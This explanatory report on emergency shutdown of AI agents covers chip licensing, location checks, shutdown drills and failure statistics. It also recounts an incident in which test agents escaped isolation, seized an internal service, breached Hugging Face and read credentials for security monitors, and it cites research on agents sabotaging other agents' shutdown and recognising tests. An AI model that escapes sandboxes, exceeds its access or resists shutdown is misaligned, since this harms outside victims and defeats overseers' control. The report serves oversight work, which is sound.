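Finally, the agent should get its permissions back gradually. It could begin by reading the web shop's code, then scan a sealed copy of the shop, and only later return to the live site. Someone other than the person who wants the agent running should approve each step. If the agent misbehaves again, the retailer can stop it while it still has little access.

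## Building interrupts into chips and data centres

Software interrupts only work if the people using them control the software. If a thief copies a model's weights and runs them on private servers, the developer has no account to suspend and no credential to revoke. But the thief still needs specialised chips and electricity, and hardware controls act on these whatever model or harness the chips are running.

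The drawback of hardware interrupts is a loss of precision, because a chip does the same kinds of arithmetic whether an agent is breaking into a payment company or summarising a hospital's emails. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with the work of nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation.

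| Design | What stops the computation | Who controls it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or network cut-off | An operator disconnects machines | The data-centre operator | In use |
| Expiring chip licence | The chip runs out of permission | Whoever signs the licences | Research |
| Location reporting | Nothing | The chip's designer and owner | Working prototypes and some commercial use |
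| On-chip controller | The controller blocks a forbidden operation | Whoever sets its rules | Research |

### Cutting power or the network

An operator can isolate a single machine by switching off its power supply or disabling its network port, usually from a remote console. Switching off a rack's power unit or disabling its network switch affects every machine in the rack. For a whole site, the operator can disconnect the outside links or shut down the power. Ordering the electricity company to cut the supply would probably not be enough, because large data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails. The order has to reach the people who control the power equipment inside the site.

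None of this needs new technology, only administrator accounts and physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies can deploy access control now, but chip licences and built-in off-switches still need research and development.

Cutting the power erases the machines' memory but not the weights in storage, so a server may load the model again when it restarts. An operator who has time should first cut the network, then save the evidence and disable automatic restarts before turning off the power.

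### Chips that need a licence to keep running

A cut-off does not help if chips have been stolen and moved to an unknown building. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its holder has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore proposes chips that stop by default and run only while they have recent permission.

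The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which uses a private key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and the chip no longer computes correctly. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence matches only one random number.

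An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would add fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 chip. The main aim is to prevent a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a government that has its own chip designers is a more ambitious goal.

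Refusing to renew a licence is a slow way to stop an agent, whereas the software permissions discussed earlier can lapse within minutes. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate users. With three days of allowance left, an agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could finish four attacks in a row on the scale of AISI's Zero Energy range. The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so it lasts even longer on a chip that is often idle.

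If the site's operator cooperates, a brief power cut would solve this problem. In Petrie's design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip could not resume work without a new licence. For stolen chips, the authoriser would have to wait for the allowance to run out.

Control of the private keys matters more than anything on the chip. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. But the public key is a fixed part of the circuit, so the authoriser could not replace a stolen key on chips already in use. Petrie leaves open who should make licensing decisions, but mentions national regulators or countries that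 have signed an agreement as possibilities.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar licences as a "pause button" for AI development. Each chip would get a budget of operations, which a central authority could renew over a network or on physical media. That could limit large training runs, but it would do less against an already trained agent. Inference uses far less computing than training, so a budget that suits an ordinary business could keep the agent running for a long time.

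Ansari's rating means that chip licences are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie had earlier proposed a quicker version that uses the security hardware already in chips, though a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single point. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require such licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

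### Chips that report their location

Location reporting cannot stop a chip, but it can help an official find the building where somebody should. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

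d ≤ ct/2

where t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds. It must be within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply proves little, however, because the cause may be an overloaded network.

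The chip keeps its own identity key, and the company running the check needs only a way to verify it. A smuggler who extracted the key could answer the check from a different machine in Malaysia, so the method depends on the chip's existing tamper protection. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

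This design is much closer to routine use than chip licences. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100 chips, and NVIDIA already sells Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that can show which country a chip is in. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA will now require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software.

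Location checks would help most with smuggled chips. They would add little in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face, where the developer already knew whose models were involved. They also do not show what a chip is computing.

### Controllers that enforce rules on a chip

A more flexible design would put the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a guarantee processor. It checks the instructions and data passing in and out of the chip against rules in its own software, and can block operations that break them. The rules could limit how much computing goes into training a model, for example, or where the chip may run.

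The same proposal includes encrypting a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only certain other devices can decrypt them. This could make a hardware interrupt much more precise, because the controllers could block decryption of one model while the chips continued to run everything else. A thief who copied the encrypted weights would also need an approved device to use them. The encryption would not protect copies that left before the system was in place.

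Whoever can change the controller's rules would hold the real power. A government could use that power to add a new safety restriction or to cripple a rival's data centre. Requiring several parties to approve changes would reduce the risk of sabotage but slow emergency updates.

Ansari compares this design with Petrie's scattered blocks and with the performance counters that H100 chips already have. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. The counters would be the cheapest starting point, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari suggests using the counters first, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed controllers later for situations that need stronger assurance.

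Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also argues that the controls should be required to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspection, rather than resist it perfectly. That standard makes sense for a treaty, whose members can respond to a violation, but it is less reassuring for an emergency stop, because the agent may have finished its work by the time an inspector discovers the tampering.

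### What the Chip Security Act requires

The US Chip Security Act is mainly an anti-smuggling bill, but the dispute over it is now about kill switches. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November it was also in the Senate's annual defence bill, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the final defence package. The text had changed little, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

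The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced data-centre chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether smugglers have diverted the chips. Ways to comply include a location check by signal, periodic inspections, or sworn confirmation from a reliable company that it still controls the chips. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so the Act would not help to stop an agent running in an American data centre.

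CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* claims that the Act mandates a kill switch for semiconductors. The June text does not support this. It does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

Supporters overstate their case too. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text doesn't require them, but it doesn't ban them either, and it preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

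The Act would require Commerce to assess stronger measures, including methods to prevent unauthorised use of chips, within two years of enactment. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them. The clause about kill switches would still apply. Even so, critics have some basis for fearing that tracking chips will lead to disabling them, since Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, wants compulsory licences next.

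Other supporters think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days instead of a year. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This criticism seems right, and Commerce could address it by choosing short-notice inspections.

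### NVIDIA's objection and foreign buyers

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against any built-in way to disable a chip. The company's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. A hidden or compulsory switch would give attackers a single way to disable them all, and owners could not remove the switch. NVIDIA accepts monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls.

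The company's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found a serious flaw in it. The comparison is imperfect, as the CyberScoop piece concedes, because the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch could make a service unavailable. CAIS Action Fund says that location checks need only a software update and cannot read a customer's data or turn off a chip.

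That reply works for location checks but not for chips that can be disabled. For those, Petrie proposes avoiding a single weak point by using thousands of independent blocks, storing no secret keys on the chip and having several key-holders. Lawmakers could also apply licensing only to data-centre chips, which would exempt medical scanners and radar. These precautions make an outsider's attack much harder, but the authoriser could still make a mistake or lose the keys on which every chip depends.

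NVIDIA's argument against tracking has weakened. In March 2026 an industry association that includes NVIDIA called the Act's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. According to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet those requirements. NVIDIA did not confirm his account, but its new rule for foreign cloud companies suggests that tracking is practical.

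A foreign buyer, such as a German hospital, might trust the security of an American kill switch and still not want Washington to control it. According to the CyberScoop piece, fear of a remote shutdown is already pushing Europe to develop alternatives to American technology. China's internet regulator has demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in NVIDIA's H20 chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. NVIDIA denied that one exists. The episode shows that suspicion can arise without any kill-switch law, but it doesn't show how much such a law would reduce sales.

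CAIS Action Fund replies that tracking could increase exports, because without it the government must either restrict sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that many chips will reach China. The group cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. A buyer that can prove where its chips are might get access that a blanket restriction would deny. This is a good argument for location checks, but a foreign government has much more reason to fear a chip that needs Washington's permission to run than one whose location can be checked.

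Sharing the keys would reduce that fear. Suppose the United States, Germany, Japan and two other countries each hold one key, and a chip's licence needs signatures from any three. The United States could not shut down a German data centre alone, because the other four could still approve its licences. A shutdown would require three countries to refuse. The same arrangement would prevent the United States from quickly stopping a dangerous agent in Germany without help. Buyers who trust none of the key-holders would still look elsewhere.

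### Stopping one model on shared chips

A developer that rents chips may have to stop one of its models without interrupting other companies' work. Suppose the developer runs 750 copies of the model across four sites with 10,000 chips each. Each copy occupies one server of eight chips, so the model uses 6,000 of the 40,000 chips. Each rack holds ten servers, and the cloud company's scheduling software has placed the copies at random among other customers' jobs.

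If 15% of servers run the model, the chance that a ten-server rack contains no copy is about 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. About 400 of the 500 racks would therefore contain at least one.

| What the operator cuts off | What the operator must know | Chips stopped | Chips doing other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each server running the model | The exact location of every copy | 6,000 | 0 |
| Every rack with a copy | Which racks contain one | About 32,000 | About 26,000 |
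| All four sites | Which sites run the model | 40,000 | 34,000 |

The first option needs a current list of every copy, including test versions and spares. If the list omitted 1% of them, seven or eight copies would keep running. The operator would also have to stop the scheduling software from starting replacements, which might otherwise treat the shutdown as a fault and move the model to other servers. If several models share a server, cutting it off would still harm another customer. And the operator needs to know which of the model's own users, such as hospitals, must switch to a fallback.

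Outsiders could not easily reconstruct this list. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, but each company's records cover only its own machines. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use. The software doesn't identify which model is answering requests, and power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

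Expiring licences would not solve the problem either. If the authoriser refused to renew the licences of the 6,000 chips, the scheduling software could move the model to some of the other 34,000. Controllers that decrypt only approved models might stop just that model, but they are years away.

An official with a few minutes to act may have a list of buildings but no reliable list of servers, and the agent may have tampered with the records. The fallback is then to shut down all four sites, which requires the least information but would still fail if a fifth site had a copy of the model. Feldgoise and colleagues add that whoever orders a stop must know how to verify that it worked. Here, someone would have to check that no server is still answering requests for the model, and check again when the power returns.

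The developer could avoid much of this damage by reserving racks for its most dangerous models. The 6,000 chips would fit into 75 racks, and an operator could disconnect those without affecting any other customer's chips. The cloud company could not fill idle servers in those racks with other work, so it would lose some flexibility and probably charge more. But a certifier could require the arrangement now, without waiting for new chips.

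## Testing whether the interrupt works

Reserved racks and separate administrator accounts should make an agent easier to stop, but a certifier can't tell from a plan whether the stop will work. When a model in training got out of its test environment on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's automatic stop failed, and a person ended the run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026). A certifier can get better proof from a drill, in which somebody orders a stop while an agent is running and an outsider records what happens.

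### Designing the drills

A certifier testing the retailer's interrupt should use the retailer's real controls and staff, and the agent's usual harness. The target should be a decoy server, owned by the certifier, that stands in for the payment company. The network should prevent the agent from attacking anything else, because AISI's incident in July showed that an exercise with an offensive agent can affect outsiders.

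Before the drill, the certifier leaves harmless markers wherever work might outlast the agent. A marker might be a task scheduled for three in the morning, a spare credential, a job that the decoy has already accepted, or a second copy of the harness on another machine. If a marker is still active after the stop, it signals the certifier's computer, which shows that something continued elsewhere. If the retailer runs weekly jobs, the certifier has to listen for at least a week. The certifier should also restart the machines to check that the agent doesn't come back with them.

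A drill on a quiet morning, with one agent running and everyone at their desks, tests only the easiest case. Staff who know the time in advance will log in and look up the phone numbers beforehand, so only the certifier and one or two managers should know the date. Netflix set a precedent for surprise tests with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours.

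The certifier should run some drills under load, because a stop command may have to share servers and network links with ordinary traffic. It can send the command at the shop's busiest hour or generate artificial traffic. In other drills, the certifier should disable one control beforehand and see whether the rest still stop the agent. An agent with a rented model has five main stopping points, so disabling each one in turn takes five drills, and disabling each pair takes another ten.

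The certifier should also run many agents at once. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control* reports that experts interviewed by Politico want developers to test agents in groups instead of one by one. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that a thousand communicating agents in the Hugging Face incident produced behaviour that no single agent could have produced alone. In a group, the stop command also has to reach more places. Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* describes a proposal for stop signals to spread through every part of an application that combines several models or tools.

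The main objection to live drills is that they interrupt real work. The retailer can tolerate an hour's pause, but a developer can't withdraw a model from every hospital for a test. It could stop one site at a time, and separately send a dummy command that every server acknowledges without stopping. These tests would show whether the command arrives and whether each site stops, but not whether the hospitals' fallbacks could cope if all the hospitals switched to them at once.

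### Measuring a stop

A drill needs at least four measures, since an operator can do well on one by doing badly on another.

| Measure | Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last action | Time from the order to the last action by the agent, or by anything it started, on any machine | The decoy's logs and separate network records |
| Share of instances stopped | Copies halted by the deadline, divided by copies running when the order went out | Cloud bills and network records, compared with the operator's own list |
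| Surviving access | Credentials, sessions, accounts and connections that still work | The certifier tries each one |
| Damage to other services | Service time that other users lose, and any lost or repeated transactions | Those services' own records |

The first measure should use the slowest agent's stopping time, because an average can hide it. If 99 agents stop in 5 seconds and one continues for two hours, the average is only 77 seconds. For the second measure, the certifier needs a count of agents that doesn't come from the operator. In the earlier example of a model running in 750 copies, an operator whose list omitted seven could still report a perfect score.

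The test also has to count damage to other services. Shutting down all four data centres in that example would score very well on the first two measures, but it would stop 34,000 chips that were doing other work.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to its *Control Room*. That figure alone leaves out how the system works and what happens when part of it fails. Every research job has an identifier, which the servers check with a central service before they produce any output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests. If the central service goes down, the servers refuse all requests.

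CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after the model stops answering. A program the model started just before the shutdown order could continue for hours, so 35 seconds is the time to end inference and may be much shorter than the time to last action. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent results for different operating conditions. A certifier could begin by switching off the central service for one group of servers at a busy hour and checking whether any of them still respond.

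### How many drills are enough

Engineers in chemical plants have long had to decide how much to trust an emergency shutdown system. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, they grade rarely needed systems by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system will not work when it is needed. The standard has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

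| Grade | Probability of failure on demand | Drills without a failure needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If an interrupt fails with probability p and the drills are independent, the chance of n drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence:

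p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 60 drills without a failure, there is 95% confidence that the interrupt's failure rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. A 5% failure rate is high for an interrupt that an organisation uses often. At that rate, an organisation with 12 emergencies a year would have a 46% chance of at least one failure during the year.

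Requiring a perfect record is strict, because an interrupt with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 drills. A certifier could allow one failure, but would then need 93 drills to show a rate below 5%, or 473 to show a rate below 1%. If the retailer repairs the interrupt after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

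The certifier should also register every drill in advance. Otherwise the retailer could keep running sets of 60 and submit only a perfect one. An interrupt that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing one set, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten.

The drills must also be independent. Suppose the retailer holds ten drills on each of six days, and each day's drills all succeed or fail together. It then has the equivalent of six results, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. Spreading the drills over different days, shifts and network conditions makes the record more informative.

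Plant engineers show that a reactor's shutdown system meets SIL 3 by calculating its failure rate from records of how often the same types of sensors and valves have failed elsewhere, rather than by shutting the reactor down 3,000 times. AI interrupts are too new to have comparable records, and running 300 full drills during a six-month certificate would require more than one a day.

A practical compromise is to test the technical parts automatically, hundreds of times, and hold perhaps 12 surprise drills with staff. Even if all 12 drills succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 22%. The certificate should state both results, because a switch that works 99% of the time is little use if the person on duty can't get into the control panel.

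### Failures with a shared cause

Combining several interrupts could greatly reduce the testing needed, if their failures are independent. Suppose the retailer can suspend the account, stop the harness or cut the network, and each method fails in 10% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in 0.1³, or 0.1%, of emergencies. It takes about 30 drills to show that one method fails no more than 10% of the time, so testing all three takes about 90. Showing a combined failure rate of no more than 0.1% directly would take about 3,000.

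However, the 90 drills would not show that the failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of each method's failures have a cause that disables all three. That cause alone makes all three fail in 1% of emergencies (10% of 10%). Adding the cases in which they fail separately gives

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

or about 1%, ten times the independent figure. A fourth interrupt with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would still account for 1%. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce the total to about 0.6%. The retailer would do better to separate the interrupts it has than to buy another.

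All three interrupts may fail together because they depend on the same login service, cloud company or employee. If they all use one list of agents, they will all miss a copy that isn't on it. A certifier can look for such links by disabling the login service, for example, and counting how many interrupts stop working. This is much faster than waiting for a shared failure to occur by chance, but it only finds links that the certifier thinks to test.

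### Why the sums are optimistic for a capable agent

The calculations assume that emergencies arise in the same mix of situations as the drills. That assumption is reasonable for a valve, but a capable agent might search for the one situation in which its interrupt fails. An interrupt that worked in 999 of 1,000 random drills could then fail every time the agent found that situation.

Other agents may also interfere with a shutdown. According to Financial Express, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in controls. The runs were in controlled environments, so 38.3% is not a failure rate for real interrupts. Still, certifying an interrupt for a group of agents after testing it on only one agent would be unwise.

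An agent may also recognise a drill, just as it may recognise a capability test, and accept a stop that it would resist in real use. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models are increasingly aware when researchers are studying them. The certifier can make this less likely by interrupting ordinary work instead of a specially written task. Companies also stop agents for routine reasons, such as maintenance, and records of those stops would add evidence with little extra effort.

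Models keep changing, and sixty successful drills with GPT-5.6 Sol would be little evidence that the interrupt works on the much more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. A test of the power supply remains useful with a new model if the agent cannot reach the power controls, but a test of whether the agent obeys a stop instruction does not.

The certifier should therefore supplement the drills with deliberate attacks on the interrupt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Outside testers could attack the interrupt in a similar way on a sealed network. A low percentage of successful attacks would not show that the interrupt is safe, because one repeatable method is enough to defeat it. If the testers found one, the retailer would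 have to fix the weakness and let them try again.

Even this would not make an AI interrupt as well understood as a plant's shutdown system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to build safety arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The failure rates are still useful because bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. An interrupt that fails in one out of ten drills with a cooperative agent is unlikely to do better against an agent that resists. A certificate should require a perfect drill record, as well as the attacks and the search for shared causes.

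### Keeping the evidence current

An interrupt can fail silently between drills, for example when an administrator's password expires or someone changes a network rule. If such faults occur at an average rate λ, and staff find and repair them only in drills held every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

λT/2

If a silent fault occurs once every five years on average (λ = 0.2 a year), an interrupt drilled annually would be out of order about 10% of the time. Testing it only at six-month certificate renewals would reduce this to 5%, and monthly drills would reduce it to about 0.8%. A short automatic check every month would therefore be more useful than a large annual demonstration, provided it tested the whole path from the order to the agent.

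A report released by California Governor Gavin Newsom in November 2026 recommends that large developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that outside testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. Testing interrupts before deployment is important because the models involved in OpenAI's July and September incidents escaped before release. The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

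OpenAI has agreed to let four outside evaluators examine some of its internal models and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The work ITPro describes does not include shutdown drills, but evaluators with this much access would be in a good position to run them.

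Continuing verification works only if the tester can choose the date, the conditions and the control to disable, and has access to the original logs and an independent count of running agents. A regulator should receive the results of every drill and every real stop, including the failures, so that an event like the one on 20 September counts against the interrupt. New drills should follow every change that calls for a new capability test, and any substantial change to the network or emergency staff. If a drill fails, the affected agent should lose real network access until a drill succeeds. The regulator should assign the tester, as it would other auditors. CalMatters reports that a staff member at METR, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, has spoken of "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

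A passed test shows that the interrupt worked on the agents and under the conditions the tester chose. It does not show that the interrupt would stop a newer model or a stolen copy of the weights moved elsewhere. It also does not show that someone would order a stop in time, because the certifier arranges the order in a drill.

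## Detecting a dangerous agent and deciding to stop it

A kill switch only helps once somebody notices a problem and decides to use it. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests more than eight days after the break-in started.

The tests belonged to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's August technical report gives clock times for the main events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also examines the agents, but OpenAI's response to the incident was outside its scope. The account of who knew what inside the company therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

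### The warnings

In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared internal service, and also saw agents reach the internet when their tests forbade it. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service to pass messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts both episodes among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

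The agents overloaded the service until it crashed on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known weaknesses blocked. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

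The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July and kept extending their access until 13 July. Hugging Face cut them off that day, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its part in the attack. A legal power to order a shutdown, such as the one proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have been of little use that week unless officials had known whose agents to stop.

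Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert because agents were attacking the company's own internal systems. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. A developer that runs offensive tests could shorten this delay by checking its own agents' network records whenever another company reports a similar intrusion.

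### How long each step took

| Step | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, counted from renewed internet access | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| Detection, counted from the Hugging Face breach | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |
| Decision to stop the tests | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Completion for ExploitGym | 19 July, 17:37 | 20 July | At most 30 hours |
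| Completion for the whole model family | 19 July, 17:37 | 29 July | About 10 days |

Slow detection did the most damage because the attack on Hugging Face was over before the alert came. The count also understates OpenAI's delay because it starts in July. Counting from the alert on 27 June would make the delay 22 days.

The decision to stop the agents took much less time, but the delay still did harm. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert on 19 July, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. With a few more hours, they might have been able to interfere with the monitoring itself.

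By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the model that had led the attack and for models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI has not published when it decided to shut down the whole family, so ten days may overstate how long the shutdown took. The six days between the staff report and the discovery of the last copy are more worrying, because they suggest that OpenAI lacked a complete list of running copies.

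None of these measures came in time to help Hugging Face. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had simply ended, including those of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later.

### Why the tests continued

OpenAI seems to have been able to stop the runs throughout these weeks. On 27 June its staff considered stopping them and advised against it. On 5 July they took the compromised service offline within hours of finding the problem, and on 19 July, the day of the alert, they started ending the runs. OpenAI's account of this period includes no case in which an order to stop a run failed.

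The staff first failed to recognise what they were seeing. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so an alert is easy to dismiss once someone has traced it to a test. Responders should have asked whether the agents were attacking anything outside their assigned targets, and on 27 June they already had evidence of this. On 5 July they attributed the damage to a flaw in one piece of software, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests, although the agents that had found it were likely to look for another.

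Information also got lost between teams. One team had seen the improvised message board in May, and the on-call responders found it in June. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. If they had known about all three warnings, they would have had much better reason to keep the tests closed on 7 July.

The third weakness was the authority to stop a run. The on-call staff in June gave advice, and OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear. An engineer who is unsure whether they have the authority to halt a colleague's experiment will probably let it continue, especially at a weekend, and 27 June was a Saturday.

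Stopping the run in June would have delayed one set of tests. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. This comparison relies on hindsight, but it supports the view that any responder should be able to stop an internal test of an offensive agent alone, and that restarting it should require approval from someone who doesn't work on the experiment.

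### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages people at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

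The main change is that, under the new rule, a severe alert stops a run unless somebody can show that the run is harmless. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If OpenAI had met both time limits on 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

In the escape of 20 September, however, less than a month after OpenAI published the rule, staff took about five times as long to end the run as the rule allows for a severe alert.

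To reduce confusion between teams, OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause a run, inform victims or restore service. It is building tools that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent, and adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

The biggest change in detection is wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents this way, but not the ExploitGym tests. It now requires such monitoring in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

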